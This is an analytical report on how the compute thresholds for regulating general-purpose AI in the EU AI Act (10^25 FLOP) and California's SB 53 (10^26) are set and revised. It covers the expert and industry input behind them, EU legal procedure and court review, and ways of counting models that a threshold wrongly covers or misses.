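# Expert input, evidence standards and industry influence in revising AI thresholds

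## What AI thresholds are and who helps revise them

An AI threshold is a number in a law that determines which AI models or developers are subject to extra duties. Most thresholds measure the computation used to train a model, and some also count the developer's revenue. The European Union settled on its number in 2023, and California enacted one in 2025. The computation used in the largest training runs grows several-fold each year, so both laws provide for changing the number later.

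Revising a threshold requires evidence about how much computing the newest models took to train, what they can do, and how many developers a different threshold would cover. Government scientists and outside experts can supply some of this evidence. Companies hold much of the rest, and the same companies gain or lose duties when the threshold changes.

### Training compute and why legislators use it

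A developer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters, using a large body of data. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step by a computer. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations a second and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. At the same rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or 5,300 running for ten weeks. In practice it takes longer, because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

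Legislators care about risk, but compute is only an indirect measure of it. Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, write that more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with more capability, and more capability tends to go with more risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also places compute further from risk than capability is.

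The case for using compute is mostly practical. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to budget for the run. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts most small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, at 2024 rates and excluding staff and all other computing. A cloud provider could confirm the total without seeing how the model works. Compute thresholds are also fairly hard to evade, because using less compute generally produces a weaker model, while a developer can train a model to score low on a capability test. Even *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a paper about ways to evade these laws, concludes that legislators use compute mainly because it identifies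 models of concern easily and in advance, if imperfectly.

Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve only as a first filter. Regulators should look more closely at models above the threshold, then use tests of their capabilities to decide which safety measures the developer has to take. On this view, a misplaced threshold does limited damage when it catches a harmless model, because the developer mainly faces some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is worse, since it may never be examined more closely.

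### The two main lines in force

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Act treats it as posing systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can challenge the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Amendments to the Act in 2026 did not change the figure, which is still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can change it by delegated act, which can amend certain parts of an EU law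 without reopening the whole law. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce providers' duties since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Senate Bill 53, enacted on 29 September 2025 and reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer and must publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The California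 Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, which invited public comment on these definitions until June 2026, gives the same two figures. The department must recommend whether to change them, and the state's register of official reports lists the first recommendations as due on 1 January 2027, in the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American threshold of 10^26 originally had different aims. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced existing models between the two figures. The EU threshold therefore covered models already on the market, while the American one, then set by an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, was just above them and would cover only later models. That distinction had disappeared by the time California wrote 10^26 into law in September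 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models and their training compute, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released that February, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

### Why a fixed number ages

First, training runs are growing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, reports that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a threshold set at the frontier is a factor of ten below it after about a year and a half. Individual models fit the trend. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok-3, released less than two years later, used roughly 22 times as much.

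The number of models above the threshold grows as training runs get larger. Epoch AI's list, which stops around the middle of 2025, has 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that Epoch AI could not confidently rule out. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These are extrapolations from May 2025, and the range for 2027 is wide, from about 10 to about 80. More recent data show no shortage of hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, but companies also use those chips to serve customers, so this growth is weak evidence of the size of any one training run.

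As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to get the same capability. A model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP this year is likely to be more capable than one trained with the same amount two years ago, and abilities that once took 10^25 FLOP start to appear in models below the threshold.

These two trends can push the threshold in opposite directions. If a law is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If it is meant to cover only the few most advanced models at any given time, larger runs are a reason to raise it. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as a moving target. Erben and colleagues add two reasons for a higher threshold: a regulator can only assess so many models, and society may learn to cope with a capability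 that once looked dangerous. They recommended 10^26 for the EU because they think the threshold works best when it picks out the top 10 to 20 models. They also said they would probably have recommended something else a year earlier, so the evidence behind a threshold can go out of date quickly too.

A threshold is over-inclusive when it catches models the law was not meant to cover. For example, GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 and no longer is, but its training compute still puts it above the EU threshold. A threshold is under-inclusive when it misses models the law was meant to cover. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, small OpenAI models that reason at length before answering, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. If a model of that kind matched the most advanced models, the EU presumption would not cover it, and the Commission would have to identify it some other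 way.

California's legislators anticipated that a threshold could cover too many developers or too few. In the opening findings of SB 53, they wrote of tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In a later finding, they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

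### Who supplies the evidence

Six kinds of supplier turn up in attempts to set or revise these numbers, and each has a blind spot.

- In-house scientists, such as those of the Joint Research Centre, know the research and what the law needs, but they cannot see unpublished training details unless a company hands them over.
- Independent panels bring a range of expertise and can weigh conflicting studies, but their members see confidential data only if the regulator obtains it and shares it. The EU's panel has 60 experts, as reported in Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).
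- Government testing bodies, such as the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can find out what a model does when they get access to it. A test of the finished model does not reveal how much compute went into it.
- Contractors can go deep into one technical question, mostly on the strength of public data.
- Public consultations bring out objections, costs and cases that officials had not thought of, but seldom secrets. California's form told contributors to leave out confidential and proprietary information, and the state reserved the right to publish every response with the sender's name.
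- Companies know their own training compute, their unreleased models and their plans. They do not know their rivals' figures, so no single company can say how many models a new line would catch.

The error in outsiders' estimates can be partly measured. When a developer publishes too little to calculate a language model's training compute directly, Epoch AI often infers it from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method is accurate enough to plot a trend, but poor for deciding whether a particular model exceeds a threshold. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold of 10^25, but Epoch AI's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3, only a judgement that they probably exceed 10^25.

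Erben and colleagues had the same problem while working for the Commission. They wrote that, among the developers of recent reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods, and that much of their guidance drew on limited data and on "informal discussion with employees of AI companies". Nothing in the study suggests those employees steered its advice, but readers cannot check what they said. The group of outside experts is also small. Lennart Heim co-wrote both the 2024 paper in defence of compute thresholds and the 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, and the study takes its growth figures from Epoch AI. These people may well be right, but because of this overlap, agreement between two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks.

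### Capture and ordinary participation

Regulatory capture is the steering of a rule or a regulator both towards the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public purpose of the law. A company that asks for a higher threshold is pursuing its own interest but may still be correct. Erben and colleagues also advised the EU to raise its threshold. So showing that companies wanted a change and got it does not establish capture.

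Firms that hold relevant knowledge have a legitimate role in revising thresholds, and California's law requires the Department of Technology to take input from industry, academics, the open-source community and government bodies. Industry was publicly divided over the bill itself. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic, which builds frontier models, among the supporters, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three more business associations as opposed unless the bill was amended.

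Suspicion of capture becomes reasonable when that openness is missing. A company might release the figures that support a higher threshold and withhold those that support a lower one, or an adviser might have an undeclared financial stake. Even without misconduct or lobbying, a regulator that can get its numbers only from the firms it regulates may come to see the problem as they do.

Four questions help tell these situations apart in every case: who supplies the evidence, what it must show, who holds the data, and who checks the suppliers, including those not backed by a company. On the second question, the AI Act calls for thresholds that "reflect the state of the art", and California's law calls for definitions that reflect technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards. Neither law specifies how many models, or how large a gain in capability, would be enough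 to justify a change.

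## The EU's 10^25 threshold and the procedure for changing it

The AI Act obliges the European Commission to replace the 10^25 FLOP threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art. By early December 2026 the Commission had not done so, although France and Germany had asked for a higher threshold and a study for the Commission's science service had recommended one. The delay is partly due to the Act itself, which sets no deadline for revision and leaves the Commission to judge how much evidence is enough.

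### What Article 51 and Annex XIII provide

A general-purpose model is treated as a systemic risk under Article 51(1) if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a formal warning, called a qualified alert, from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 51(2), a model above the compute threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so nobody has to test it first. A provider that contests the presumption carries the burden of proof, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025), its comparison of the draft and final guidelines.

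When the Commission designates a model itself, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the list opens with technical properties: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or stand-ins for it, such as cost, time or energy) and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Later criteria cover capabilities, and the Commission writes in its FAQ that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. The last criteria concern reach, and the annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to a model. The annex gives no weights or minimum scores, so the Commission's staff must build a case for each model, which makes designation a slow substitute for moving the threshold.

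Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to add benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from spring 2025, uses weaker wording, stating that the Commission "may update the threshold". The two versions are consistent only because the duty applies "when necessary", and the Commission decides in the first instance when a change is necessary.

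The article also does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Its examples of relevant developments are better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which can justify changes in opposite directions. The Commission's questions and answers suggest raising it, since they describe the purpose of an update as continuing to single out the most advanced models as the state of the art moves. They also mention the option of adding other thresholds while keeping the existing one.

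### What the Commission must gather before it acts

The Commission faces few binding requirements when it changes the threshold. Article 97, reproduced as amended on the European Commission's *Article 97* page, requires it to consult experts designated by each member state before it adopts a delegated act, but it need not follow their advice. It must also be able to show that the change is necessary, and it must meet the general duties of care and reason-giving that the EU courts enforce. Neither Article 51 nor Article 97 requires it to consult companies, the public or its own scientific panel.

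Recital 111 names more groups to consult, though as part of the law's preamble it guides interpretation and creates no duty of its own. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the AI Office "should engage with the scientific community, industry, civil society and other experts" to inform changes to the threshold. The recital lists industry alongside the other groups, with no order of priority and no mention of conflicting interests.

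The recital also contains the nearest thing in the Act to a standard of proof. It says that thresholds, tools and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. Taken literally, that standard is hard for a proxy as crude as compute to meet. A compute threshold is more likely to meet it when combined with benchmarks, which the recital says should supplement the threshold.

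In its better-regulation rules on preparing legislation, the Commission commits to more than the Act requires. Article 97 refers to one of these, the 2016 Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making, for how the Commission consults national experts. In that agreement the Commission also agrees to gather all necessary expertise before adopting a delegated act, including through public consultation. If it expects the act to have significant economic, environmental or social effects, it must also carry out an impact assessment, which studies the options and their costs and benefits. Under its internal guidelines, it also normally publishes a draft delegated act for four weeks of public comment. It is again largely up to the Commission to decide whether a new compute threshold is significant enough for a full impact assessment. Governments may press for extensive consultation in any case.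 In the minutes of a spring 2025 meeting of the AI Board, which brings together the member states' representatives, the Commission recorded that several members wanted more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods.

The Commission could also take several steps that the Act does not require for a revision but that would help it defend the new threshold if somebody later challenged it in court. It could ask every provider for its compute figures and compare them with outside estimates, or count the models that each candidate threshold would cover. It could test the models that a higher threshold would no longer cover, to see what they can do. It could also ask the scientific panel for a written opinion and publish it.

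### The objection period

Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, it must simultaneously notify the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit. Under Article 97(6), each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either blocks the act. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can amend the number. If both say early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time.

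The only fixed dates in Article 97 concern the Commission's delegated power, and the Commission could meet them all without reviewing the threshold. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024, and the Commission must report on it at least nine months before that period ends, so by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

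### How the EU courts would review the evidence

A company challenging a revised threshold would start in the General Court, which hears most private actions against EU institutions. When an institution has made a complex scientific or economic assessment, EU judges ask whether it committed a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion, rather than redoing the assessment themselves. They are stricter about procedure. The institution must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, and Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires it to state its reasons.

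The leading case on scientific advice is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), from 2002. The Council, fearing that antibiotic resistance would spread to people, had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to speed animals' growth. The EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the drug. Pfizer, the manufacturer, argued among other things that the Council had no proper scientific basis for overriding the committee.

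The court ruled against Pfizer, holding that an expert opinion does not bind the institution because experts have scientific authority but neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility. However, an institution that departs from an opinion must give specific reasons for its own findings, compare them with the committee's, and explain why it rejects the committee's findings. Its reasoning must at least match the scientific level of the opinion. It can rely on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence of at least equal weight, and it can also use the parts of the opinion it does not dispute. The court added that expert advice should meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency.

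Applied to the AI Act, this would leave the Commission considerable discretion. Suppose the scientific panel advised that models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could still help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. To reject that finding and raise the threshold to 10^26, the Commission would need technical evidence as good as the panel's. It could also accept the finding and still raise the threshold for a stated policy reason, for example that it would designate such models individually. *Pfizer* distinguishes between assessing a risk, which is the experts' job, and deciding how much risk society should accept, which is the job of the political institutions. The Commission also has an incentive not to request an opinion, since it must explain a departure only if an opinion exists and the Act does not oblige it to request one.

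EU courts can annul a delegated act because the evidence behind it is flawed. In 2022 the General Court annulled part of a delegated regulation in which the Commission had classified certain powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen. The EU's expert committee had relied on a study of rats and had used the wrong particle density when it checked whether the dose had overloaded the animals' lungs. The court found a manifest error because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in 2025. A compute threshold that depended on one flawed estimate could be annulled for the same reason. However, the legal scholar Samuel Carey argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible and uncertain legal category. That vagueness makes it harder for a challenger to prove that the Commission applied the category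 wrongly.

Access to the courts is also uneven. If the Commission lowered the threshold, a company whose model became subject to the duties could probably sue, since the act would affect it directly. A civil society group that objected to a higher threshold would struggle to show that it was directly affected, and would have to rely on a member state or the Parliament to bring the case. The Commission therefore faces more legal risk when it adds duties than when it removes them.

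Suing over inaction is harder still. In *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14), decided in 2015, the General Court held that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones. It rejected the Commission's argument that it first needed an impact assessment. But the chemicals law set a deadline, 13 December 2013, and the AI Act sets none for revising its threshold. A government that sued would have to prove that a revision had become necessary, and judges give the Commission wide discretion on that question.

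### The record from 2023 to 2026

The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no compute threshold. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, the Council and Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models. Their negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. Recital 111 describes 10^25 as an initial threshold but doesn't explain how it was calculated. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, the best-known frontier model of that year, is about twice the threshold, so 10^25 covered the 2023 frontier while exempting nearly all other models. This suggests that the negotiators chose the figure for that purpose, though they may have had other reasons. Without a stated derivation, the Commission cannot revise the threshold by applying the original formula to new data.

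In a document dated 20 January 2025, before the duties had begun to apply, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators by 2 August 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). The request was part of France's contribution to a package for simplifying EU rules, and the same document asked for measures against large non-European competitors and more support for European AI start-ups. The account in MLex, a regulatory news service, mentions no data on compute or capabilities. Allowing for the ordinary three-month objection period, the Commission would have had to adopt the new figure by about 2 May, only a little over three months after the French request.

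By that summer, Germany had joined France in seeking a higher threshold to ease the burden on their local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent people warning of AI's dangers, also supported a revision, along with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. Their support makes it hard to describe the demand as purely commercial. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from the wider simplification of digital law and planned to brief the member states at the AI Board's meeting on 18 September 2025.

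It is unclear whether that briefing took place. The transport technology association ERTICO summarised a Commission release of 24 October 2025 about an AI Board meeting, at which members heard about global AI developments and the first months of applying the rules for general-purpose models. Either item could have included the threshold, but the summary does not show that it did. No published plan for a revision followed.

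The Commission did revise a different compute figure, the one indicating which models count as general-purpose. Its draft guidelines suggested an indicative 10^22 FLOP, and the final version, published in July 2025 after public consultation, used 10^23, as Orrick's comparison shows. Guidelines do not need a delegated act or an objection period, so the Commission could evidently make this change within a few months.

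In February 2026 an internal Commission document set priorities for the year's secondary legislation under the Act. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the criteria for designating a systemic-risk model had become a lower priority. But the heading of LexisNexis' summary of the same document, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), includes a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. Both can be true, because the Act gives the Commission separate powers to change the threshold and to update the Annex XIII criteria. LexisNexis also cautions that a low priority did not necessarily rule out adoption that year.

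Two months later, the review had not led the Commission to commit to an update, despite calls from experts and governments. Observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), who reported both points in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

Legislators could have changed the figure themselves in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, but they did not. Mondaq's list of the key changes deals mainly with high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act. Legislators amended Article 97 to add new delegated powers but kept the existing power to amend the threshold. This outcome matches the Commission's preference for keeping the threshold out of the simplification package, though it does not prove that the preference caused it.

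Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 with the threshold unchanged at 10^25. The AI Office can now demand technical documentation, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). When the AI Board met again on 18 November, its agenda included a review of technological developments, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute. His summary mentions no plan to revise the threshold. As of early December 2026, the threshold had not changed, and no draft delegated act appears to have been published.

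### Reasons for waiting and reasons for acting

Legal certainty is the best reason for leaving the threshold unchanged. Developers plan training runs long in advance, and a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Changing the threshold every year would complicate that planning. In the Council of the EU's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), a compilation of national comments, Ireland called fixed and predictable timelines essential for legal certainty, and Finland wanted companies to have enough notice of new requirements. Those comments concerned other parts of the Act, but the same reasoning would apply to lowering the compute threshold. It applies much less to raising it, which would remove duties rather than add them.

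Weak evidence was a better reason in 2025 than it is now. Expert advice on the number was still shifting then, and outsiders could make only rough estimates of most companies' training compute. But an error of a factor of about two matters little when the choice is between 10^25 and 10^26. The larger uncertainty is about what the models in between can do. The Commission is now better placed to answer that question, because providers have had to notify it of models above the threshold since August 2025 and the AI Office has been able to demand documents from them since August 2026. Verification is still a problem. Uuk reports that The Future Society and other groups complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

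Limited staff could justify either updating the threshold or leaving it alone. Preparing a delegated act takes people away from enforcement, but so does supervising every model above a threshold that has not changed for three years. If training runs have kept growing four- to fivefold a year since the December 2023 agreement, the largest are now 64 to 125 times bigger than they were then, and many models well behind the frontier exceed 10^25. The Commission can handle individual cases by designating models and by considering providers' challenges to the presumption, but each case also takes staff time, and the number of cases rises as more models cross the threshold.

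The safety incidents of 2026 may also have made a higher threshold politically unattractive. Uuk's newsletter describes the Commission asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent incidents, while campaigners demand full enforcement. Raising the threshold now could look like a retreat, even though both companies' most advanced models would almost certainly stay above 10^26. The change would mainly benefit developers further behind, including some of the European firms that France and Germany want to help.

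On balance, the case for a published review is stronger than the case for any particular number. The Commission might have good reasons for keeping 10^25, such as a finding that models just above it are still dangerous, but it has not published them, and the Act does not require it to. The timetable also makes a quick correction difficult. The AI Board should next meet in early March 2027. Unless Parliament and the Council both said early that they would not object, a new figure adopted by the Commission then would take effect in early June at the earliest, or in early September if either of them asked for more time.

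## Testing whether a compute threshold catches too much or too little

Erben and colleagues' 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre is the most detailed advice the Commission has received on its 10^25 FLOP threshold. Their case for raising the threshold to 10^26 depends largely on how many models each threshold would cover, and forecasts of that number vary enormously. They had much less evidence on what models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP can do, which matters more in choosing a threshold.

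### Where the advice came from

After legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the Joint Research Centre studied the Act's rules on general-purpose models internally, with two outside experts, and concluded that it needed more scientific work. From September 2024 to June 2025 it ran a pool of 15 outside experts, working closely with the AI Office. The experts advised on the Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models and wrote six reports, which the Joint Research Centre announced on 14 October 2025.

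Joint Research Centre staff edited the reports and the AI Office gave input, but a disclaimer attributes the opinions to the authors alone. The compute study doesn't explain how the Centre chose the experts, and it contains no declarations of their financial interests.

Eleven of the 15 people wrote five of the six reports, so the pool was also smaller in practice than those totals suggest. The same four researchers wrote both *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) and *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025). Joaquin Vanschoren wrote *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025) alone and co-wrote the report on high-impact capabilities. Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote the compute study with three others, also directs Epoch AI.

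### Measuring how much compute a model took

There are two common ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve, usually 20 to 60% for language models. The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

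A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training then takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published unusually full details. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, and reported 30.84 million chip-hours, or about 78 days on all the chips. Assuming 40% utilisation, the hardware method gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Both estimates are about four times the EU threshold and less than half of California's.

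When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that companies report both estimates and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together, but the annex to their study specifies the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. This makes almost no difference for Llama. But if a company reported 8.5 × 10^24 by one method and 1.2 × 10^25 by the other, the geometric mean would be just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean just below it, so the Act would presume systemic risk only if the regulator used the geometric mean.

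The rules on what to count can matter far more than that. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters, because the inactive ones add no computation for that token.

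They would also count any computation that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, learned by playing against itself, and working out each move took about 500 times as much compute as training on it. A rule that ignored the self-play would miss nearly all the compute. But they would leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models, even though Recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. If regulators followed this advice, a company could shift compute from the training run to generating good data and end up with a stronger model below the threshold.

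### Aiming for the top 10 to 20 models

Erben and colleagues would set the threshold so that it captures about the top 10 to 20 models until the next review. They leave the exact number to a study of the market. With compute growing four- to fivefold a year, a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for roughly a doubling.

Suppose that 5 × 10^25 FLOP would pick out the right models today. A threshold meant to last six months would be about 10^26, and one meant to last a year would be 2 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^26. Either would miss some of the intended models at first. Frequent reviews keep the number missed small, but the EU procedure limits how much they can help, because the largest training runs would grow by another 40 to 50% during the three months Parliament and the Council ordinarily have to consider an objection.

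Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would also catch many old, weak models. They would prefer that the Commission designate dangerous small models individually.

This is a workable plan for an office with limited staff, but it depends heavily on the target of 10 to 20. If the AI Office doubled its staff, the same reasoning would support a lower threshold, even though the models had not changed. The Act requires thresholds to reflect the state of the art, and staffing is a weak measure of that.

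### Strategic disclosure

Strategic disclosure is releasing, timing or withholding information to influence a regulatory decision. Erben and colleagues compare three ways of updating a threshold and warn that companies could use strategic disclosure to sway any of them.

A dynamic threshold would follow the largest known training run automatically, for instance at a tenth of its size. If the largest known run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A company with several models just above this threshold could exempt them all by announcing a run of 10^27 FLOP. A company that wanted its smaller rivals to stay covered could keep the size of its largest run secret. Tying the threshold to the trend across many large models would make both tactics harder. A dynamic threshold would still make planning difficult for developers, and it would not account for better algorithms.

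Regular reviews are easier to plan for and give officials time to consult and collect evidence. But because the dates are known in advance, a company that wanted a higher threshold could publish reassuring test results just before a review and hold back worrying ones until afterwards.

Under ongoing assessment, a permanent expert body follows the field and can propose a change at any time. It can react quickly and build up expertise, though developers may face new duties at short notice. Companies no longer have a fixed review date to plan around, but any disclosure could trigger a change. A large company could, for example, demonstrate a dangerous capability in a small model it never intends to release, hoping for a lower threshold that would mainly burden smaller competitors.

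Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year in their summary but lean towards ongoing assessment in the main text. A permanent body could do both. Whichever system the Commission chose, companies would be less able to disclose information strategically if the AI Office used its powers to demand the same figures from every provider.

### Counting the errors

A compute threshold can make two kinds of error, as the table shows.

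| | Has high-impact capabilities | Lacks high-impact capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | Correctly covered | Wrongly covered (over-inclusive) |
| Below the threshold | Wrongly missed (under-inclusive) | Correctly left out |

Raising the threshold reduces the number of models wrongly covered and increases the number wrongly missed. To compare two thresholds, a regulator has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Let the cost of wrongly covering a model be 1 and the cost of missing one be *k*. The total cost of a threshold is then:

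cost = (models wrongly covered) + *k* × (models wrongly missed)

The next table applies this to 100 models, of which 20 have high-impact capabilities. All of its figures are invented.

| Threshold | Wrongly covered | Wrongly missed | Cost if *k* = 5 | Cost if *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 51 | 1 | 56 | 71 |
| 10^26 | 4 | 6 | 34 | 124 |

If missing a model is five times as bad as wrongly covering one, 10^26 is the better threshold, but if it is 20 times as bad, 10^25 is better. The two are equally good when this ratio, *k*, is 9.4. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 removes 52 models from coverage, of which 47 are harmless and 5 have high-impact capabilities, and 47 divided by 5 is 9.4. A regulator choosing between these two thresholds therefore needs to test only the models between them.

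Testing a few of the 52 models would not show that the rest lack high-impact capabilities. If the AI Office tested 10 at random and found none with these capabilities, as many as 12 of the 52 could still have them, at 95% confidence. With 12 such models, the break-even value of *k* would fall from 9.4 to 3.3, and the case for 10^26 would be much weaker.

The Commission's power to designate individual models also affects the result. If it promptly found and designated half of the models that each threshold missed, the break-even value in the original example would double to 18.8. Erben and colleagues rely on this power when they recommend 10^26, so their recommendation depends on how well the AI Office can find such models. A lower threshold is also less of a burden if providers of harmless models can easily rebut the presumption.

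### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

The Act judges high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, so a model can lose them without changing, because others improve. In December 2023 the largest known training run was that of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A model at the EU threshold had used a fifth as much. If the largest runs have grown fourfold a year since then, a model at the threshold used a twentieth as much compute as the largest after one year, an eightieth after two, and now uses less than a three-hundredth. Each year the threshold covers more models that are far behind the leaders.

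Indexing the threshold would have kept it in the same position relative to the largest runs. The indexed threshold is 10^25 × *g*^*t*, where *g* is the yearly growth factor and *t* is the number of years since the base date. The table gives its values for early December 2026.

| Base date | Fourfold growth | Fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, political agreement on the Act | 6.4 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^27 |
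| August 2024, Act enters into force | 2.5 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^26 |

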